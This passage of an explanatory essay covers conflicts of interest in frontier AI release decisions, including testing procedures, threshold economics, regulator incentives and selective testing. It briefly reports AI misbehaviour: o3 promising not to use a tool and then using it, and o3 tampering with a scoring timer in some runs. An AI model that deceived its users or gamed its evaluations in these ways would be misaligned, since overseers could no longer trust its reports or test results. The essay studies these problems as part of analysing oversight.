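# Conflicts of interest in AI deployment tests and acceptance thresholds

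## How a release decision is made and who controls each step

Developers of the most capable AI models, called frontier models, largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. They rely on deployment tests, evaluations whose results determine whether a model goes into use and with what safeguards. The developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides what result is good enough. It also earns the revenue from release, while much of any harm would fall on other people. This creates a conflict of interest, and proposed remedies range from outside review to legal authority over release.

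Most large developers set out how they make release decisions in a safety framework, a published policy that covers dangerous capabilities, the levels at which they call for action, and the safeguards that must follow. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine give conditions for halting a deployment, but only seven commit to bringing out a model's full abilities during testing.

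### One decision, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a newly trained general-purpose model, but its safety staff worry that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. This account follows the procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Other developers divide the work somewhat differently, and OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

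The developer starts by defining the harm it wants to rule out, which determines what the tests look for. OpenAI uses "severe harm" to mean events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, sets a far lower threshold. The risks it covers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. After defining the harm, staff write a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how the model would help them.

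The developer next chooses the tests. It cannot cause a real catastrophe as a test, so it measures proxies. For biology, OpenAI questions the model on five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. These automated tests have an "indicative threshold", a score that the company sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Slower and more expensive work can then check whether the automated scores reflect the model's real abilities. This work includes laboratory studies and red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from the model.

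The developer must also decide which version of the model to test and how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. A commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, so it may score low even if it has the knowledge being tested. OpenAI says it tests a version that almost never refuses, using the highest settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Better elicitation techniques keep appearing after a test is over, so OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

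OpenAI staff run the tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The committee compares the scores with the thresholds, but it also weighs how sound the tests were and any other evidence. It can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for deeper study. If the automated scores are low, it can end the review there. It can also use its discretion to be more cautious. OpenAI reports that it has treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were.

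If the model is over the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It may train the model to refuse more reliably, monitor users for misuse, or restrict who gets access. A second report to the committee lists the routes to harm, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the remaining risk. The committee then recommends release or asks for more evidence or stronger protection. OpenAI tells the committee to keep such requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

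The chief executive makes the final decision. The company then publishes a system card, a report that describes the model, its tests and their results. OpenAI promises to give its reasoning for major deployments, but reserves the right to redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property.

| Step | Who normally holds the choice | Where outsiders may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Safety team drafts, internal advisory group approves | Experts and government bodies comment; some laws define harms |
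| Choose the test | Safety team | Subject experts help to write it |
| Choose model version and elicitation | Safety team | Evaluators work with the access the developer grants |
| Run the test | Safety team | Evaluators run further tests, usually by invitation |
| Compare with the threshold | Internal advisory group | Experts may give an opinion |
| Add safeguards | Safety and product teams, with review by the advisory group | Evaluators may try to break the safeguards |
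| Decide | Chief executive or delegate; a board or trust may have a say | No regular place in the company's procedure |
| Publish | The company | Some laws require a report |

OpenAI's chief executive gives final approval for a release. The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, accepts any remaining risk on the company's behalf, and may decide without the group's participation. The board can reverse the chief executive's decision, and its safety committee can demand information.

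Anthropic, another frontier developer, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who can elect board members. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the board and the Trust must both approve Anthropic's risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists. In April 2026 Anthropic also authorised the Trust to request external review of these reports and to approve the company's selection of reviewers.

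Developers mostly decide whether outsiders take part. OpenAI commits to third-party testing when it deems that a deployment warrants it and the testing is available and feasible. GovAI explains that Anthropic must have an independent party review the risk report on a "highly capable" model, but only if Anthropic judges that it has significantly redacted the report. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described agreements in November 2026 that let four outside evaluators work with OpenAI's internal models, code and staff. These agreements let outsiders see and criticise much more than before but, on ITPro's account, leave the release decision with OpenAI.

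### Capability thresholds and acceptance thresholds

This procedure involves two kinds of threshold, which public discussion often confuses. The first, a capability threshold, is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give meaningful help that enables a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) to create a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline for comparison is a person with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

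An acceptance threshold is the test result or level of remaining risk at which release is judged acceptable. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They use the figure to show the form such a threshold could take and do not claim that it is the right one.

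A model can cross a capability threshold, which concerns what it can do, and still meet the acceptance threshold for release, which concerns what is likely to happen once people have it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release the model under stronger safeguards. The decision then depended on whether those safeguards reduced the remaining risk enough.

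Published frameworks tend to be much more specific about the first kind of line. OpenAI describes its biology threshold in some detail, but its standard for release is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under OpenAI's procedure, the advisory group and then the chief executive decide what is sufficient.

The vagueness reflects a real difficulty, which is that testing alone cannot establish such a small probability. If the figure is one in ten million and 100 people a year tried to use the model for mass murder, each attempt could have at most about a one in a billion chance of getting past the safeguards and killing a thousand people. A few thousand trial attacks by testers could not show that the chance was that low. The developer would have to rely on many kinds of evidence, including how hard the remaining steps are for an attacker.

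Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in the particular setting where people will use it. It starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. If the developer points out that it followed its own safety framework, the case must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. Critics in those industries say the method can create false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think well of it. Safety cases for frontier AI remain largely a goal, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them "an aspirational north star".

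Even a perfect safety case would not settle how much risk is acceptable. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an app that detects skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could come close to the 99.8% accuracy claimed for one such app. A developer choosing a pass mark has to weigh missed cancers against false alarms, and the data cannot determine the right balance. The paper is about high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, which are a different class from frontier models, but its reasoning applies to both because no measurement of a model can determine what chance of a thousand deaths the public should accept.

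### Release and internal use are separate decisions

A developer can use a model for months before any customer sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Employees may use it to write code or help build the next model. The system may run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version.

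Internal use also carries different risks from public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists three: outsiders may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and the model may pursue unintended goals while it works inside the company's systems. Testing after internal use has begun comes too late for the last two risks, and testing before public release does little to prevent theft, whenever developers do it. METR accepts that testing before public release is probably necessary, but argues that developers should at least check for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

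Developers have begun to separate decisions about internal deployment from decisions about external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as stages with different protections. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal activities on Astra, a model it had not yet released to the public, until they met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

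The separation also means that when a developer postpones a public launch, it loses sales but can keep using the model to speed up its own research. Stix and colleagues expect this advantage to grow, and think companies may use some of their most capable systems internally without ever releasing them. A rule that applies only to public release would leave those systems untested.

### What makes this a conflict of interest

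A conflict of interest exists when someone responsible for a judgement that others depend on has their own stake in the answer. It arises from the person's role, so a judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict when that company comes before her court, however honest she is and however she would have ruled. The usual response, which requires no proof of bad faith, is to change who decides or add a check.

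An AI developer writes the test for its own model and sets the pass mark, even though it gains from release and loses money when release is delayed. Many of its staff may care a great deal about safety, and the company would suffer from a disaster that customers or courts traced to its model. These facts weaken the conflict of interest but do not remove it, because the developer would bear only part of the harm.

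Anthropic's account of its Trust also treats a conflict of interest as a matter of position rather than character. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company as saying that the arrangements aim to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic". An accusation about conduct is separate and needs its own evidence. ITPro reported that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The conflict of interest would exist even if that allegation failed.

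### The case for leaving the choices with the developer

Developers have serious reasons for wanting to keep these choices. Their staff know the model best because they have watched it through training, can test the version that does not refuse requests, and can examine the data and code behind an odd result. An outsider who tests only the public product may miss an ability that the developer's own team would find. Buhl and colleagues consider safety cases useful partly because they draw on developers' expertise and resources and let each developer choose the methods that suit its system.

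Testing also takes computing power and specialised staff, which frontier developers already have. Giving more people access to an unreleased model can create more opportunities for someone to steal or misuse it.

An internal process can also be faster. OpenAI wants automated tests partly because it now releases models more often, and a slow external process could fall behind those releases. A developer can stop quickly when something goes wrong. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent risks, and the company could halt work on Astra without first persuading an outside body.

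These arguments are strongest for the technical steps, where they support having the developer run most of the tests and assemble the evidence. They are much weaker support for letting the developer decide how much risk other people must accept, because knowing a model well gives it no special insight into that question. The need for speed also supports letting the developer stop a release more strongly than letting it approve one, and the developer could keep the power to stop while someone else held the power to approve. Buhl and colleagues note that in industries that already use safety cases, the developer typically writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a regulator may make the decision.

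## How the costs of delay and harm move the acceptance threshold

A developer and the public can agree about how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether to release it, because they stand to gain and lose different amounts. A short calculation shows how far apart their acceptance thresholds can be. It compares releasing a model now with releasing it later, after more testing or with stronger safeguards, and it uses five quantities:

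- *p* is the probability that releasing now causes a particular harm that waiting would prevent.
- *L* is the total loss to everyone if that harm happens.
- *k* is the share of *L* that the developer bears.
- *G* is the developer's gain from releasing now instead of later, which is its own cost of delay.
- *S* is the gain to everyone, including the developer, which is the cost of delay to society.

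A developer that releases now gains *G* and can expect to lose *p* × *kL*. If it cares only about its own finances, it will release whenever *p* is below *G*/(*kL*). Everyone together gains *S* and can expect to lose *p* × *L*, so the public would accept release whenever *p* is below *S*/*L*.

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a few weeks' delay would cost the developer $200 million and everyone together $300 million. The harm would cost $50 billion, of which the developer would bear 10%, or $5 billion. The developer's threshold is then $200 million divided by $5 billion, or 4%, and the public's is $300 million divided by $50 billion, or 0.6%.

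Now suppose both sides put the probability of harm at 2%. The developer expects to lose $100 million and gain $200 million from the release, while everyone together expects to lose $1 billion and gain $300 million. The developer releases because other people would bear most of the loss, not because it has misjudged the risk.

The developer's threshold divided by the public's is *G*/(*kS*), or about 6.7 in this example. The two thresholds are equal when *k* is *G*/*S*, or about 67%. The developer does not have to bear the whole loss for the thresholds to match, because it does not receive the whole benefit. If it bore the whole loss, it would be too cautious and would hold back some models that the public would be better off having.

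| Share of the loss the developer bears (*k*) | Developer's threshold | Compared with the public's 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 67 times as high |
| 10% | 4% | 6.7 times as high |
| 67% | 0.6% | The same |
| 100% | 0.4% | Two-thirds as high |

The gap would also close if the developer gained less from speed. With *k* still at 10%, *G* would have to fall from $200 million to $30 million.

### Competition and the developer's cost of delay

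A few weeks matter a great deal in this market because leads are short. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If rivals keep to their own schedules, four weeks of extra testing would use up more than half of a seven-week lead. A high score does not guarantee sales, though. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so some real leads lasted longer.

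Anthropic's finances suggest how much a lead can be worth. The company filed to go public in October 2026, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives a lower figure, $16.3 billion, for the whole first half of the year. If a new model raised sales by a tenth, each week of delay would cost about $130 million in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, since running the model costs money and some customers would buy later.

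Rivals also force down the price of older models. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, according to Yeni Şafak. Cheaper competitors follow soon after each advance. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average.

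Developers have large bills to pay whether or not they release anything. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers. Its income depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slower growth than the company expects could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. A company in that position may see a delay as a threat to its survival, even if one with more money or fewer spending commitments could absorb it.

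Investors who value a company on its future growth add to the pressure to release a model, but they cannot always order a release. Anthropic's founders will largely keep control through a special class of shares, according to thezvi. The founders' wealth and their hopes for the company still depend on its growth.

Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less cautious competitors, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that competition encourages AI companies to advance capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work. This is evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show that any particular release came too early. The paper cites other scholars for its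 claim and does not measure the effect, and companies selling shares have legal reasons to list every threat they can think of.

Some of what a developer gains by moving quickly comes from its rivals. Suppose $150 million of the $200 million in the example is profit from customers who would otherwise have bought a similar model elsewhere. The developer counts this $150 million in *G*, but *S* covers everyone, so the rivals' loss cancels it. *S* includes only the remaining $50 million plus whatever users gain from having the new model sooner. Users would have to gain $250 million to bring *S* to $300 million.

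This is why developers may be willing to wait together when none will wait alone. If all its rivals paused too, the developer would keep the $150 million it would lose by pausing alone. Its cost of delay would fall to $50 million, and its threshold would drop from 4% to 1%. Anthropic's position is that it would slow the development of frontier models alongside other developers but not alone. thezvi reads its filing to mean that it will accept evaluators inside the company whether or not others do, but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. However, a joint pause delays more of the benefits to the public, because it postpones every model at once.

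### How much of the harm the developer bears

Courts can make a developer pay for harm, and Anthropic warned investors that people might sue it over what its models do. But if a criminal uses a model along with other tools, the victim may struggle to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm.

American courts do not automatically excuse a company for following common practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Many tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that skipped a cheap, effective test because its competitors also skipped it could face the same argument. Kierans and colleagues also want AI companies to remain responsible when other people misuse their systems, as nuclear operators are when poor security allows a third party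 to cause harm. This responsibility would raise *k*, and compulsory liability insurance might too.

Other laws lower what companies must pay for harm. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the nuclear industry must pay for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to it. The cap helps victims get paid quickly but, as Kierans and colleagues point out, does not limit the damage an accident can do.

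Bankruptcy limits a developer's losses in much the same way as a legal cap. Suppose the developer in the example would fail after losing $5 billion. If the possible harm grew from $50 billion to $500 billion, the public's threshold would fall from 0.6% to 0.06%, but the developer's would stay at 4% because it would still have only $5 billion to lose. Once the possible harm exceeds what a developer can lose, a developer guided only by money has no reason to take more care as that harm grows.

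The largest developers can pay for a lot of damage. thezvi reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which could in principle cover the whole loss in the example. But that money would cover only about 13% of a $1 trillion loss, even if nobody else had a claim on it.

Reputation can make a developer careful about harms for which nobody could sue it. Anthropic warned that a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results, NDTV Profit reports. The developer may even lose more from a small but embarrassing failure than society does. A chatbot that insults a customer does little damage to society, but the developer could lose millions in sales to a competitor. The competitor gains those sales, so they hardly count in *L*. The effective value of *k* can then exceed 100%, which would make the developer too cautious about minor scandals even if it was too relaxed about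 disasters.

The difference between a developer's own losses and everyone's also affects what it discloses. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else and that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The criticism is somewhat harsh, since CBS News reports that Anthropic warned in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a prospectus exists to tell investors what could happen to their money, so it is a poor source for a full estimate of other people's losses.

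### Why regulators may be too cautious

Moving the decision to a regulator would remove the developer's financial stake, but regulators have interests of their own. If a regulator approves a product that kills people, the victims can be identified and journalists will ask who approved it. If it delays a product that would have saved lives, the people who die may never know that the product could have helped them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) makes this argument about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and says the unseen victims of delay lie in an "invisible graveyard".

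Suppose a regulator takes the full blame for harm but only a tenth of the blame for the public's cost of delay. In the earlier example, it would approve release only if the probability of harm was below 0.06%, a tenth of the public's threshold. It would block a model with a 0.3% chance of causing the harm, even though the public would expect to gain $300 million and lose $150 million from its release.

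FEE promotes free markets, and its commentary mostly explains why regulators might behave this way. As evidence that drug standards are too strict, FEE cites *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), a statistical analysis whose findings are more mixed than FEE's headline suggests.

A drug trial can lead regulators to approve a drug that does not work or reject one that does. Regulators conventionally allow a drug with no effect at most a 2.5% chance of approval. For a trial of a given size, a stricter limit means rejecting more drugs that work. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated which limit would do the least expected harm to patients for 25 leading causes of death in the United States.

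They assumed an ineffective drug would also have side effects, and rated the average severity of harm from medical treatment at 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with the disease, so they measured the harm of that mistake by the deaths and disability each disease causes under existing treatments. They gave each drug an even chance of working. They also counted the harm of delay, since every extra patient in the trial makes everyone else wait longer for a drug that works.

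For a trial of fixed size, the best pass mark is

*d*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*d*

where *d* is the average result to expect from an effective drug, *c*₁ is the harm per patient from approving an ineffective drug, and *c*₂ is the harm per patient from rejecting an effective one. An ineffective drug has an expected result of zero. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the best pass mark lies halfway between the two expected results. If the disease is much worse than the side effects, the pass mark falls. For pancreatic cancer it comes out at 0.59, compared with the conventional 1.96.

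| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.86% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.64% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.05% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.25% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.32% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.22% |

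The best limit was above the usual 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases, which supports the charge that the standard is too cautious. For the other five, including diabetes, breast cancer and prostate cancer, the standard was too lax. Montazerhodjat and Lo mainly criticize the use of one standard for diseases with very different stakes.

Their exact percentages are less reliable. Raising the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% moved the best limit from 27.9% to 51.2%. They also assumed that side effects are equally severe for every drug, and that each drug either works by a fixed amount or does not work at all. A later version of the analysis, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), adds that many other choices affect the balance between the two mistakes, including which patients to study and how long to follow them.

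It also matters who decides how to weigh each mistake. Montazerhodjat and Lo observe that someone dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about side effects than a publicly traded drug company would, because its shareholders would pay for any lawsuits. They suggest that a panel of patients, later joined by doctors, industry executives and others, could advise on how to weigh the mistakes. FDA officials alone would make the final decision, so that no group could manipulate it.

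This reasoning only partly applies to AI. A dying patient who takes a risky drug hopes to benefit from it. Someone who dies in an attack that a frontier model made possible may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. Customers' willingness to accept danger is therefore weak evidence of what the acceptance threshold should be for everyone else.

Even an unbiased regulator can shut out good products because its tests are imperfect. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, study a system in which a developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. They look for terms under which developers that meet the rules expect to profit and those that break them expect to lose money. Such terms exist only if the failing results form a closed, convex set, which means that a random mixture of two failing models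 must also count as a failure. Otherwise a developer could send some queries to one bad model and some to another, and pass without improving either. A regulator that prevents this will reject some developers that do meet the rules.

Singh and colleagues show that a checklist can have this problem even when each item would work alone. Their result concerns what rules can achieve when a regulator sees only a sample of a model's behaviour. It leaves out competitive pressure, because they assume that one developer's reward does not depend on what other developers do.

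### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation depends on *p*, the chance of harm, which nobody can measure well for a rare disaster. If honest experts put it anywhere between 0.2% and 5%, their estimates fall on both sides of the developer's 4% threshold and the public's 0.6% threshold. A developer that wants to release can then rely on the more optimistic experts without openly accepting a higher risk. Competition makes this worse because, when several companies have similar models, the one with the lowest estimate of the danger will tend to release first, and it is also the one most likely to have underestimated the danger.

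The value of *p* also depends on what rivals will do. If another company is about to release an equally dangerous model, waiting prevents less harm, so the case for delay is weaker. Each developer may be right that its own release adds little risk, even though together they create a danger that none of them would have created alone.

A threshold for one release does not limit the total risk from many. Suppose that each of the 17 models that took the lead on Epoch AI's index had carried a 4% chance of the $50 billion harm, and that these risks were independent. The chance of at least one such harm would have been about 50%. At 0.6% for each model, it would have been about 10%. These per-model risks are hypothetical, but they show that a threshold that looks tolerable for one launch can allow an alarming total risk when developers launch every few weeks.

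Some harms are also irreversible. If a model gives bad advice, the developer can often withdraw it after the first complaints and limit the damage, but it cannot recall a pathogen or a model whose files have spread across the internet. A developer that waits can usually still release the model later. This is a reason to wait for better evidence, and a simple comparison of expected losses may miss it. It also makes little sense to treat human extinction as a large loss that enough profit could justify.

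But delay can also kill people. Suppose a medical model would save 20 lives if the developer released it a month earlier, but might cause a disaster that killed 10,000. Counting lives instead of dollars, the public's threshold would be 20 divided by 10,000, or 0.2%. A regulator that ignored the 20 deaths would set the threshold at zero.

Delay can also leave computer systems exposed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports about 1,500 disclosures of serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest figure before Mythos, an Anthropic model that selected partners could use early. The rise is consistent with defenders using AI to find flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first, but it does not establish how many of the discoveries were due to Mythos or how quickly anyone fixed the flaws. A developer can give a model first to the people most likely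 to prevent harm, instead of releasing it to everyone or to no one. This obtains part of *S* while keeping *p* lower than a general release would.

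## How the choice of test can produce a pass

A developer can get a risky model released without changing its acceptance threshold by using a test that the model is likely to pass. Every number in the system card and the description of the method can still be correct. The choices that made a pass more likely may be deliberate, or they may come from many small decisions by busy people who all want the launch to go ahead. An outsider who sees only the results can seldom tell which happened.

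A developer wants a high score on a coding test that customers will read about, but a low score on a test of whether its model can help someone build a weapon. Weak testing for dangerous abilities therefore tends to favour release, because a tester who tries less hard or runs out of time will usually find fewer of them.

### Hazard, version and effort

Testing whether a chatbot will help with biological weapons does not show whether it will encourage a lonely teenager to harm himself. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers generally picture the user as an adult with typical mental abilities. Internal testing teams consist mostly of adults with technical jobs, and a message they recognise as manipulation may look like friendly conversation to a child. The paper collects incidents such as one in which a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a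 coin to a live plug. These incidents illustrate how a model could pass every test for one group of users and still endanger another, but they cannot show how often developers overlook a group or whether a different test would have prevented any one case.

The hazards named in a developer's policy also determine which findings count toward its thresholds. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, its advisory group judged that o3 did not reach the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that o3 would promise not to use a certain tool and then use it. OpenAI (2025) published this finding in the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Apollo thought it unlikely that either model would cause a catastrophe by scheming. But deception was not one of the three categories,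 so the finding could not by itself put o3 over any of those thresholds.

The developer then decides which version of the model to test. Training often continues until shortly before release, so testers may receive a checkpoint, a copy saved at an earlier stage. If later training adds a dangerous ability, they will miss it. The tested version can also be more capable than the released one. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests, found that the released o3 did much worse than a preview version tested earlier, according to The Decoder. The preview's scores led customers to overestimate the product. On a test for dangerous abilities, the same mismatch would have made the developer too cautious.

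Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities, can change the result even when the right version is tested. When METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, it spent about one working day per model on elicitation and warned that other scaffolds might have worked much better. It also capped how much text a model could process in each run. METR looked at whether the cap mattered and expected that a higher one would not substantially help any of the models except one. If a developer reports a limit without such a check, readers can't tell how much ability the test missed.

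Scoring also involves a choice. In 5 of 24 runs on a task about making a program faster, o3 tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer so that the program appeared faster. METR scored successful cheating as zero. That is reasonable for measuring whether o3 can speed up programs, but a tester who wanted to know whether o3 could defeat a safety check might count the same runs as successes.

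### Less time for tests at OpenAI

A short deadline makes most of these problems worse. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources and less thorough work. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that sources blamed the hurry on competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

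The report also said that OpenAI had committed to giving models extra training on dangerous subjects, to see how dangerous a determined person could make them, but had done this only with older and less capable models. It said the company had tested checkpoints instead of the models it released, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. It said that no common standard required the extra training, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The point about automation is partly persuasive. A computer can run in an afternoon what once took a team weeks, so the drop from six months to days does not mean that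 OpenAI did a thirtieth of the work. But automation saves less time on laboratory studies, or when experts need time to think of a new line of attack.

METR's work on o3 gives firmer evidence because METR described its own limits. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR tested o3 in "a relatively short time" with simple scaffolds and expected that more effort would produce higher scores. The work took 15 days according to OpenAI's system card, which confirms that METR used earlier checkpoints, and three weeks according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. METR estimated that o3 could complete, half the time, tasks that last about an hour and a half, but given these limits the model could probably do more.

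This does not show that OpenAI should have held o3 back. METR did not think its results indicated a significant risk of catastrophe, though it said testing abilities before release was not enough on its own to manage risk. It is hard to decide how to treat a test that ends too early. After testing the older o1-preview, METR said it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities. A developer that wants to release a model can treat the highest score so far as its best estimate of what the model can do, while a cautious one would treat the model as over the threshold until further work ruled that out. OpenAI says it has taken the cautious approach with some models.

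OpenAI has since described a wider range of outside tests. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) reports that outside groups tested GPT-5 for autonomy, deception, biological risk and cyberattacks. Those working on biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safeguards. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained them to behave as dangerously as possible, spent several weeks getting outside comments on the method, and changed the training in response. This answers part of the complaint about extra training, at least for those models. Because OpenAI paused Astra in 2026, the 2025 reports are also a poor guide to how the company treats every launch now. Its account of outside testing still includes no minimum time for a review.

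### Repeating a test until the model passes

An unsafe model that would probably fail any single test can still be likely to pass at least one of several. Suppose it has a 10% chance of passing each of ten independent tests. Its chance of failing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so its chance of passing at least one is about 65%. A developer that runs all ten and publishes one pass has told the truth about that test, but readers may wrongly think an unsafe model had only a 10% chance of giving the developer a pass to publish.

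Real tests are rarely independent. If two tests use similar questions, a model tends to get the same result on both, so the second test adds less to its chance of passing at least one. In the extreme case, all ten tests give the same result, and a model is no more likely to pass one of the ten than to pass a single test. The middle column below shows a case in between, in which half of all unsafe models have an 18% chance of passing each test and the other half have a 2% chance.

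| Number of tests | Independent | Partly correlated | Always the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 36% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 52% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% | 10% |

Correlation between tests has the opposite effect when the model must pass every test. Ten independent tests would let an unsafe model through only once in ten billion tries, while ten identical ones would let it through 10% of the time. Varied tests therefore give much better protection than repetitive ones if the developer has to report every result, but they also make a lucky pass much more likely if the developer can choose which results to report.

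The number of attempts the model gets at each task also affects the result. If a model can write working attack code in 10% of attempts, a test that allows one attempt per task will give it a score of 10%. An attacker who can try ten times, with the same independent chance each time, will succeed 65% of the time. So a developer that wants a reassuring result would allow the model few attempts at each dangerous task and give itself many chances to pass the whole test.

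A model is more likely to pass a small test by chance. In one part of the o4-mini evaluation, OpenAI used only 30 prompts about violent extremism, which it noted was a small number, and the model correctly refused 28. A model that would comply with 5% of such requests has about a 21% chance of refusing all of 30 independent prompts, but almost no chance of refusing all of 300.

Choosing when to stop testing can have a similar effect. A developer might check the results after each tenth of the data and stop as soon as the model passes. If a single check at the end has a 5% chance of passing a model that only just deserves to fail, ten checks at equal intervals raise that chance to about 19%. Staff can also stop looking for mistakes too soon. Tests often contain faulty tasks or broken software. Someone will usually investigate an alarming score, but if nobody looks as hard at a reassuring one,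 staff will correct the errors that made the model seem dangerous and leave those that made it seem safe.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

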